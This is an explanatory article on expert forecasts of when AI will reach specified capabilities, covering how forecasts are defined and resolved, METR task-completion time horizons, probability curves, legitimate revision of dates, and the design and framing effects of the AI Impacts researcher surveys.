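# Time horizons in expert forecasts of when AI will reach specified capabilities

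## The parts of an AI forecast

An AI forecast is a prediction of what artificial intelligence will be able to do at a future time. It may concern a single task, such as folding laundry, a whole occupation, or a machine that outperforms people at everything. Academics have surveyed AI researchers for such predictions since at least 2009, and forecasting websites, research groups and the heads of AI companies now publish their own forecasts, which people in the field call "timelines". Governments and firms use them in planning, and news reports often reduce them to a single year.

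A complete AI forecast specifies a capability, a way to tell whether a machine has it, a date, a probability, and the conditions under which the probability holds. Many forecasts leave out most of these parts, which can make them sound more definite than complete ones.

### Completing one sentence

The claim "AI will be able to do a software engineer's job" is almost impossible to disprove. It has no deadline, so if no machine does the job by 2040, the speaker can say that one will later. It also doesn't specify what counts as doing the job. If machines write most of the code at some company, the speaker can claim success, and a critic can reply that engineers do much besides write code.

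A forecast needs to define the capability it predicts. The AI Futures Project, a small group, publishes regular forecasts of AI progress. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition applies only to that company, not to other employers such as banks and hospitals. It also describes a hypothetical choice, so the company could have an Automated Coder and still employ all its engineers. The forecast therefore doesn't imply that engineers will be out of work.

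The definition rests on a choice that no company is likely to face, so nobody can observe the answer directly. A forecast also needs a test that settles the question under rules set beforehand. Forecasters call this step resolution. One candidate test comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of software tasks and records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve giving its chance of success at each task length. The model's task-completion time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%, or 80%, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

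Forecasters at the AI Futures Project used this measure as a stand-in for the Automated Coder. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the requirement at an 80% horizon of one year of human work, down from three years in an earlier estimate. By August the group conceded that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would, and it added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and one on revenue. Current tests also can't reliably measure horizons as long as a working year, which is about 2,000 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

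METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models continued to improve on work that a computer can check but did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A software engineer's job includes both kinds of work. Once a forecaster specifies the test, a reader can look up the result and judge how much of the job the test misses.

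The next part is a date, such as the middle of 2028. Without a date, a forecast can never be shown wrong, because there is no day on which a reader can check it. The date also determines how far ahead the forecaster is trying to predict.

"Time horizon" has two meanings in writing about AI. The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, so a forecast made in 2023 about 2047 has a horizon of 24 years. METR's task-completion time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do at the time of testing, based on how long those tasks take people. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated it at about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% success, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. This estimate includes no forecast date. It also does not measure how long the model can work unattended, since AI usually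 finishes such tasks much faster than people do.

A date alone still implies a certainty that few forecasters have, so the sentence needs a probability. Probabilities also show how far apart two forecasters are. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, describes this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), and put the chance under 50%, "but not so far under". Both forecasts concerned the same milestone and year, so the disagreement was modest. A single probability is hard to check, because a 50% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. Readers need many forecasts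 to check a forecaster. Of a hundred events given a 30% chance, about thirty should occur.

The last part of a forecast is its conditions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in their 2023 survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The 2027 forecast from the AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments agreed to halt the training of larger models, that forecast would no longer apply, and it would be unfair to count it as a miss.

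The conditions attached to a forecast can change its probability a good deal. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of being reached in 2027 if nobody slows development and a 10% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely. The overall chance is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.475, which is slightly below 50% even though the forecast assuming no slowdown is above it.

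The claim about software engineers might now be that there is a 50% chance that, by the middle of 2028, a panel named in advance will find that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. This forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. The full statement is too long for a headline, which is one reason parts of forecasts get left out.

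### The curve behind a median year

A single date and probability is only part of a forecast, because a forecaster who gives a 50% chance by 2028 must also have some view about 2027 and 2040. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues treat a full forecast as a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives the probability that the event has happened by each year. They asked each researcher for three points and fitted a smooth curve through them.

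Here is such a curve for an imaginary forecaster at the end of 2026:

| By the end of | Chance that the event has happened |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| 2029 | 35% |
| 2032 | 50% |
| 2040 | 75% |
| 2060 | 90% |

The curve never falls, because an event that has happened by 2029 has also happened by 2032. It does not have to reach 100%. The remaining 10% covers the chance that the event happens after 2060 or never happens.

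The median year is the year at which the curve crosses 50%, here 2032. The chance of arrival within a period is the curve's value at the end of the period minus its value at the start. For 2028 and 2029 together, that is 35 − 10 = 25 percentage points, or about 12.5% for each year. The next three years share 15 points, or about 5% each. A summary would report 2032, but this forecaster gives that year only about a 5% chance and considers 2029 more than twice as likely.

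The best-known figures in the field come from the 2023 survey, in which the researchers together gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Subtracting leaves 40 percentage points for the twenty years in between, an average of two points a year, which implies a chance of around one in fifty for 2047 itself. "50% by 2047" means that the respondents on average thought arrival by that year as likely as arrival later or never. On this forecast, arrival in 2035 or in 2065 would be no great surprise.

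A forecast's median year can also move just because time passes. If 2029 ends and the event in the table has not happened, the forecaster has to drop the 35% probability assigned to the years through 2029 and scale the remaining 65% up to 100%. If F(t) is the old probability that the event happens by year t, the new one is (F(t) − 0.35) / 0.65. This reaches 50% where F(t) was 67.5%, which falls in 2038 on a straight line between the table's entries. A forecaster who has learned nothing else should therefore move the median from 2032 to 2038.

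News can also shorten a forecast. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the change to newly tested models, a revised version of METR's measure, a higher estimate of its growth rate, and a lower bar for what counts as an Automated Coder.

### Feasibility and adoption

Employers may not adopt a machine that could do an engineer's work, because adoption also depends on prices, law, trust and habit. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". They set a lower bar for single tasks, counting a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year, should it choose to. A task can therefore be feasible before any machine does it. Cost does enter the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires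 the machine to be cheaper as well as better, so one that matched an engineer at ten times the salary would not qualify.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US policy research organization RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when common products use it and when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. Language models drafted most of the review, and its human authors checked and revised it. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after early adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Very capable AI might also speed up its own deployment. The time between capability and effects therefore needs a separate forecast,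 with its own uncertainty. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

People easily confuse capability with adoption. Sarma and colleagues themselves describe one of the survey's milestones, the full automation of labor, as requiring economic deployment, although the survey's definition repeats the instruction to ignore adoption. Other writers take more care. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to the dates at which AI would handle tasks that take a human a workday, a week, a month and a year. It warns that these dates are extrapolations and "not a forecast of product replacement".

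### Who makes the forecasts

The largest series of surveys of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts. Its October 2023 survey received answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues caution that these respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general skill at forecasting.

Some panels combine several kinds of expertise. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, puts questions every month to computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. It also includes superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Unlike AI researchers, superforecasters have a record of good forecasts, but they often have no special knowledge of AI. According to Sarma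 and colleagues, there is no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise should count for more in forecasting when human-level AI will arrive.

Anyone can join an online forecasting community such as Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions into a continuously updated forecast. The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus's criteria for settling the question are less demanding than many definitions of AGI, so 2033 is not directly comparable with the survey's 2047.

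Company leaders tend to give the earliest dates. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted models that perform like Nobel laureates in many fields within one to two years. Company leaders see unreleased systems, which is a good reason to take their forecasts seriously. But they also raise money based on these expectations, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms investing the most are often those with the shortest timelines, so their spending is weak independent evidence for their dates.

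Specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 blog post. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Forecasts about advanced AI are usually conditional, and they look much further ahead than most questions on which any forecaster has a track record.

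### Why dates matter to policy

Some policies make sense on almost any timeline. Sarma and colleagues include technical expertise in government and the capacity to evaluate AI systems among these. Other policies depend on when powerful systems will arrive. The case for strict near-term safety requirements depends on such systems being close, while the case for a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers depends on their being further away.

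Forecast dates matter when governments plan help for workers. Sarma and colleagues would tie spending to observed effects, such as layoffs and wage changes, rather than to predictions. But broader unemployment insurance, retraining programs and benefits that move with the worker take years to legislate and set up. A program that takes five years and starts at the beginning of 2028 would be ready at the end of 2032, the median year in the table above, so on that forecast there is an even chance that the capability arrives first. Slow adoption would delay the effects on workers, though nobody knows by how much. For a planner with a long lead time, the early part of the curve matters more than the median.

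Preparing for the earliest date can take resources away from present problems for the sake of a speculative scenario, and hasty regulation can burden small firms more than the large ones it is aimed at. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise planning for a range of dates and agreeing in advance on signs that would prompt a change of plan. They give the example of an AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, which should lead planners to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines. They do not expect such signs to change policy automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to stay useful for years, and policy did not change dramatically in response to any one of these.

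## Forecasts with no date, a vague date or a moving date

Many public claims about AI come without a curve, so planners can't use the early part of one. Some have no date, some have a date too vague to check, and some have a date that moves later each time it approaches. For any such claim, a reader can ask what observation, in what year, would show it to be wrong.

### Undated and vague claims

The claim that AI will replace radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, names no year, so no observation can show that it is wrong. In 2016, however, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, and said that people should stop training them. Comparing the best software with practising radiologists in 2021, over the full range of scans they read, could have shown that he was wrong.

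The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website that lists AI forecasts, counts Hinton's claim as false because the number of radiologists in the United States has grown. That growth is evidence against his advice about training, but it doesn't establish how well software reads scans, since hospitals may keep hiring radiologists even where the software is better.

A forecast with a vague date is almost as hard to prove wrong as one with no date. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at everything, is "in sight". That phrase gives no year by which the claim could be judged. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially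 solved" within a generation. The Archive counts a generation as thirty years and marks the claim false in 1997. A generation could as easily mean twenty years or thirty-five, and "substantially" is also open to dispute. Minsky's deadline has certainly passed by now, but a reader in 1990 could not have known whether it had.

Probabilities can be vague too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that AGI will "probably" be developed before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He did not define AGI precisely enough to settle whether it had arrived. Even with a precise definition, the forecast would not be proved wrong if AGI did not arrive by then, because he said only "probably". The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more probably than not be built in the twentieth century. The Archive lists this as a falsified prediction, but Good claimed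 only better than even odds, so the absence of such a machine by the end of the century did not prove him wrong.

### Dates without definitions

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965) that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". His forecast has a deadline and a clear test, because a single job that no machine could do in 1985 would refute it, and many such jobs remained.

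Simon had made another, more successful forecast for 1985. In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of that year, he expected people to keep their advantage in flexible problem solving, using their senses and hands, and moving over rough ground. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the essay's predictions had held up "remarkably well". The two forecasts are compatible because the book concerned what machines could do, while the essay concerned how firms would divide work. People can keep the work at which they are relatively best even if machines can do all of it.

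Company heads now give nearer dates, but in terms that are harder to test than Simon's. Late in 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Gizmodo reported that a Google system won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Musk's defenders could cite the medal despite any everyday tasks the system failed, so refuting his prediction would have required a list of tests fixed in 2024. Musk also gave a "100%" chance that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030. A failure would refute a forecast made with certainty, but nobody knows how to measure humanity's combined intelligence.

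Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. At the end of 2027, an observer could test this by looking for a large class of tasks at which most people still beat the best AI, but the result would depend on whether "almost all things" includes plumbing and nursing.

Anthropic has also predicted very powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examined how to check that prediction. It predicted that Anthropic's forecast would be clearly false by the middle of 2027, but warned that some kinds of automation would take longer to judge and that public evidence could lag if companies kept their strongest systems in-house. The probability Anthropic assigned to its forecast was also unclear, because some of its statements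 used words such as "we expect", which suggest a chance above 50%, and others read differently.

OpenAI has dated goals, which people easily mistake for forecasts. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company can sensibly aim for a date it has only a 30% chance of meeting, so a missed goal does not show that anybody's forecast was wrong. To dispute the claim about the intern, an outsider would need examples of routine research work that human interns finish and OpenAI's system does not. OpenAI will have missed the later goal if its staff still have to choose and direct the experiments in March 2028. The company decides how to interpret both results unless it publishes a definition first.

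### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

For Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), two assistants searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. Only 95 (37%) gave a date for human-level AI. The rest included plans for building it, scenarios of what would follow, and arguments that it was impossible.

Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to one year. He used the midpoint of a range, the 50% year if the predictor gave one, and the middle expert's date if a source reported several experts. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to decide whether the predictor meant a range or an end date. He also kept predictions of AI slightly below or above human level, reasoning that the two were about equally common.

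The dates often differed by fifty years. The most common horizon was 16 to 25 years. Of the 62 predictions that the paper labeled expert, 21 (34%) fell in that range, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Fifteen of the dates had already passed without human-level AI, and their horizons followed much the same pattern as the rest. In 2012, nobody could say how far off the other 80 were. One popular explanation for the clustering is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make a predictor's work seem relevant but too distant to embarrass the predictor. Armstrong and Sotala regarded the clustering among experts as only weak evidence for this explanation. They found less support for another theory, that people expect AI just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

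Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper is best known for concluding that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, but that conclusion came from a spreadsheet mistake. Their data had no column for expertise. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, worked out that they had misread a column recording how each predictor had reached a date as a record of expertise. One possible entry, "expert authority", covered both unexplained expert intuition and laypeople who relied on experts, and 62 predictions had that label. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

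Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that 54% of predictions by people working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were more than 75 years ahead. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The people working on AGI expected it sooner, but the breakdown doesn't show which group was more accurate.

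If predictions differ by a century, most individual predictions must be badly wrong. AI Impacts adds that the distribution of all the dates could still be informative. It also notes that recent predictions resemble older ones, which is weak evidence that new information has not affected them much.

### In defence of leaving out the date

A person can know where a technology is heading without knowing how fast. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that comes from steady work and money, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. Video games, for example, usually come out within a reasonable time of their announced dates, even though making them is creative work. But few mathematicians would try to predict when a famous conjecture will be proved. Armstrong and Sotala remarked that the age of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859,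 suggested nobody was about to solve it. Mathematicians proved it with the help of AI in November 2026. Somebody who said in 2012 that it would be proved one day was right, but had no good grounds for naming 2026.

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 29 years after their deadline, so the prediction would have been correct if they had given no date.

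An undated claim that human-level AI will come eventually also rules something out, since some philosophers have argued that such AI is impossible. Members of the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts appeared in the previous section, make a claim of this kind in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They say that AGI and superintelligence "will eventually be built and might be built soon", but that they cannot confidently predict a year.

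Still, a forecaster who is unsure of the speed can draw a wide curve. Eli Lifland, a member of that group, did this in August 2026 for the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Lifland and colleagues reported that he gave a 10% chance of its arrival by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The last two dates are more than 40 years apart, which shows how unsure he was of the speed, but readers can still check the curve as the years pass. A forecast of "eventually" gives a government no reason to act this year rather than in 2050.

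### When a forecaster may move a date

An honest forecaster will sometimes have to keep moving a date. The joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away wrongly implies that anyone who does so must be making excuses.

Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gives a capability a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and the same chance p of arriving in each year if it has not arrived before then. Then (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, so p is about 6.7%, and the median year is 2030. The chance of arrival within the first five years is 1 − 0.5^(5/10), or 29.3%.

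Now suppose that 2025 comes and the capability has not arrived. The yearly chance is still 6.7%, so the chance of arrival over the next ten years is again 50%, and the median moves to 2035, still ten years away. The forecaster has done nothing wrong, since they gave this outcome a 70.7% chance in 2020.

The median is therefore a poor guide to whether a revision is legitimate, because it normally moves later when nothing happens. The probability for a fixed year makes a better test. In 2020 the forecaster gave 50% to arrival by 2030. By 2025 there are two possibilities:

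- The capability has arrived, which had a 29.3% chance, and the probability for 2030 is now 100%.
- The capability has not arrived, which had a 70.7% chance. Five years remain, so the probability for 2030 is now 29.3%.

The average of the two later probabilities, weighted by how likely each was, is 0.293 × 1 + 0.707 × 0.293 = 0.5, which is the figure the forecaster gave in 2020. The weighted average should always equal the earlier forecast, because a forecaster who expects their probability next year to average 60% already has reason to say 60% today.

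FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), a blog post from a forecasting company, states the rule as "Good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update." A Bayesian is someone who revises probabilities according to the evidence. The wording is slightly too strong, because the rule only requires the expected change to be zero. The forecaster in the example knows in 2020 that the probability for 2030 is more likely to fall than rise. It has a 70.7% chance of falling 20.7 points and a 29.3% chance of rising 50 points. Multiplying each chance by the size of the change gives about 14.6 points in both cases, so the expected fall and rise cancel out.

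A second forecaster might also give 50% by 2030, but only 2% by 2025. If the capability has not arrived by 2025, the probability for 2030 should fall only to 0.48 / 0.98, or 49%, and the median should hardly move. If this forecaster moves the median to 2035, something besides the passing of time must have changed, and a reader can ask what it was. A forecaster who does this every five years without new evidence has made a mistake in the original probabilities or in the revisions.

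The same arithmetic limits how long a forecaster can reasonably keep saying "twenty years away". Someone who assumes a constant yearly chance of success, with a median wait of twenty years, can say it every year without contradiction. But the chance of sixty years passing without success would then be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. After sixty years, the forecaster should suspect that the assumed yearly chance was too high, and give a date more than twenty years away.

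### How named forecasters have revised their dates

Few people publish enough dated forecasts for anyone to apply this test, but Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo do. Their group published *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The table gives each man's median year for AGI, which they define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

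| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | none on record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early entries are rough. Lifland reconstructed the 2070 figure from Kokotajlo's Metaculus forecast, which gave a 30% chance of a somewhat different milestone by 2040.

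Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about three and a half years later. If his yearly chance had been constant, one year without AGI would have moved it by one year, and the other two and a half years would have to come from new information. He had accepted a new argument, by Lifland and another forecaster, about the gap between doing well on benchmark tests and doing real work. He also thought that events were running more slowly than in *AI 2027*. In July 2025, Lifland moved his own forecast later, partly because the group had found errors in its forecasting model. Correcting a mistake is a good reason to change a date, but it also shows that the earlier date was less reliable than it seemed.

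Lifland's earlier revisions are harder to excuse. His median moved from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031, always earlier. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going earlier would have been 1 in 32. He wrote in 2022 that he had badly underestimated AI's progress on two academic tests, which was new evidence. He recalled a weaker reason for the mid-2024 move, which was that he had spent time around people who expected AGI sooner.

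Newspapers misread the later dates that the group published around the end of 2025 and exaggerated the delay. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years from 2027. But 2027 had been the group's modal year, the single most likely one, which often comes before the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario was released, and that other team members' medians were later still. Comparing his medians for April 2025 and January 2026 gives a delay of about two and a half years.

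FutureSearch's tracker follows 15 forecasters and groups, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the Metaculus community. It uses forecasts of when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though FutureSearch admits that this definition fits some of the forecasts only loosely. From 2023 to early 2025, most forecasters moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

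These runs in one direction look suspicious, but the 15 forecasters watch the same releases and talk to one another, so their moves are not 15 separate pieces of evidence. The reversals might also mean that forecasters overreact to a few months of news. If so, a large move one way would tend to be followed by a move back, which would also fail the test. Three periods are too few to tell. FutureSearch's author admitted having a good idea of which way the next revision would go, and took that as a reason to revise at once.

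The next revisions moved the forecasts earlier. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that replaces a company's human researchers, would arrive before 2029. Lifland's median was about 2030. In November both expected it in 2027, mainly because a METR report estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. Evidence that a forecaster thought so unlikely justifies a large revision. It also suggests that the forecaster's curve was too narrow or in the wrong place, and the group looked for what was wrong with its model.

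Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters could have seen the report coming. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid progress for months, and he asked what anyone had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. If the forecasters expected METR to confirm those accounts, their August probabilities were too low by the test above. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues had mentioned that some company researchers expected automated AI research sooner than they did, but had put little weight on it. Some caution was reasonable, because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR came from outside the company. That explains why the August figures were lower than the companies' own, but doesn't show that they were as high as they should have been.

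Some of the change over 2026 comes from a change in the question. In August the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would assume AI development proceeds as fast as technically possible. Until then its members had been inconsistent about whether to allow for governments or companies slowing it down. Dropping that allowance makes a forecaster's date earlier even if they have learned nothing new about AI.

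Others changed their minds in the same weeks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade or more away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

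### Asking the same people again

Most surveys of AI researchers draw a new sample each time. When the median forecast year changes between editions, the researchers may have changed their minds, or different researchers may have answered. Only surveying the same people again can separate these two explanations.

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 respondents to a 2016 survey and could match the answers of 49. The combined forecast of these 49 researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2062 in the 2016 survey and by 2076 in the 2019 survey. If the yearly chance of HLMI were constant, the three years and four months between the surveys would have moved the median only to about 2065. The remaining eleven years look like a real change of mind, but the group was so small that the shift was not statistically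 significant.

The full samples' forecasts for HLMI barely changed, from 2058 in 2016 to 2060 in 2019. However, respondents in 2019 were asked about an easier milestone, which required machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than a typical paid worker. Forecasts for some single tasks changed much more. The median year for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller fell from 2059 to 2034. Researchers can expect particular tasks decades sooner without changing their HLMI forecast, because HLMI also requires machines to do the hardest task.

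Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a larger comparison, from the LEAP panel. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters forecast how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

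The question specifies a fixed year, so the test for legitimate revision applies directly. The average rise was small, but some participants made larger changes that mostly cancelled out. About 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one, while the other 74% stayed within one level of their first answers. A single revision cannot show whether the panel moves predictably in one direction, but this one gives little sign that it does.

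The 264 answers don't show whether the panel moved its dates. In 2026 the institute asked for the year by which most panelists would agree that AGI exists, defined as a commercial system that beats most professionals at non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. Assuming it happens before 2100, the experts' median was 2050. The panel had not answered that question in 2025.

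## Asking for a year or for a probability

One of the LEAP panel's questions gave a year and asked for a probability, and another asked for a year. For any single event, both kinds of question should produce the same curve of probability over time. A forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance of happening by 2045 should answer "50%" when asked about 2045 and "2045" when asked for the year the chance reaches 50%.

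AI researchers' forecasts depend on whether they are asked for a year or for a probability. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked about half the respondents to ESPAI, its survey of AI researchers, for the year by which a capability will have a given probability of arriving, and the rest for the probability that it will arrive by a given year. Those asked for a probability have forecast much later dates.

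### Who answers and what they see

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first edition of the survey in 2016 with three collaborators. They surveyed authors from two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 edition, described in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), asked authors from the same two conferences almost all the same questions. In 2023 the group added three more conferences and a journal. This probably made little difference to the results, since authors from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

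For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts listed everyone who had published at the six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. It first tried the survey on two random groups of 1,003, offering payment to only one group, and after comparing the replies it offered everybody $50. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which gave people with strong views about AI risk little reason to reply more often than others.

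No respondent saw every question. In 2023, a random draw sent the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to 1,714 people and a similar question about automating every occupation to 774. Each person also got four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. Another draw decided which form the questions about dates would take:

- A fixed-probabilities question asks how many years it will be until the event has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. In 2016 the questions about tasks described these as "a small chance", "an even chance" and "a high chance".
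- A fixed-years question asks for the probability that the event will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years.

For HLMI the longest span is 40 years instead of 50 because of a typing error in the 2016 edition, and the 2023 edition still used 40. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers, then averages the curves from both groups.

Each respondent gets the same form of question throughout the survey, to avoid confusion, so the survey cannot show whether any individual's answers to the two forms would conflict. But because the forms are assigned at random, the two groups should hold the same opinions on average. If their answers differ by more than chance allows, the difference is due to the form of the question.

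### The headline dates

These are the combined results for HLMI, with both forms included:

| Edition | Whom AI Impacts invited | Replies | Year of a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 2,052 | 2042 |

In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still described the results of the 2024 edition as "coming soon". The group published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The researchers had answered in December 2024, so the newest forecasts in the series don't reflect later developments in AI. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies, after removing people it had invited by mistake. It thinks the sample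 probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the six venues.

Portfolio gives 2059 as the forecast from the 2022 survey, while Grace and colleagues give 2060. The difference is probably due to rounding, since Grace and colleagues put the forecast 37 years after a survey held in mid-2022. With either figure, the forecast hardly changed in the first six years of the series, then moved 12 or 13 years earlier between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

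### How far apart the two forms are

In 2023 the fixed-years group put the 50% point for HLMI 34 years away, in 2057, and the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away, in 2040. The headline year of 2047 lies between them. If AI Impacts had used only one form of the question, the headline year would have been seven years earlier or ten years later, with the same pool of researchers surveyed in the same month.

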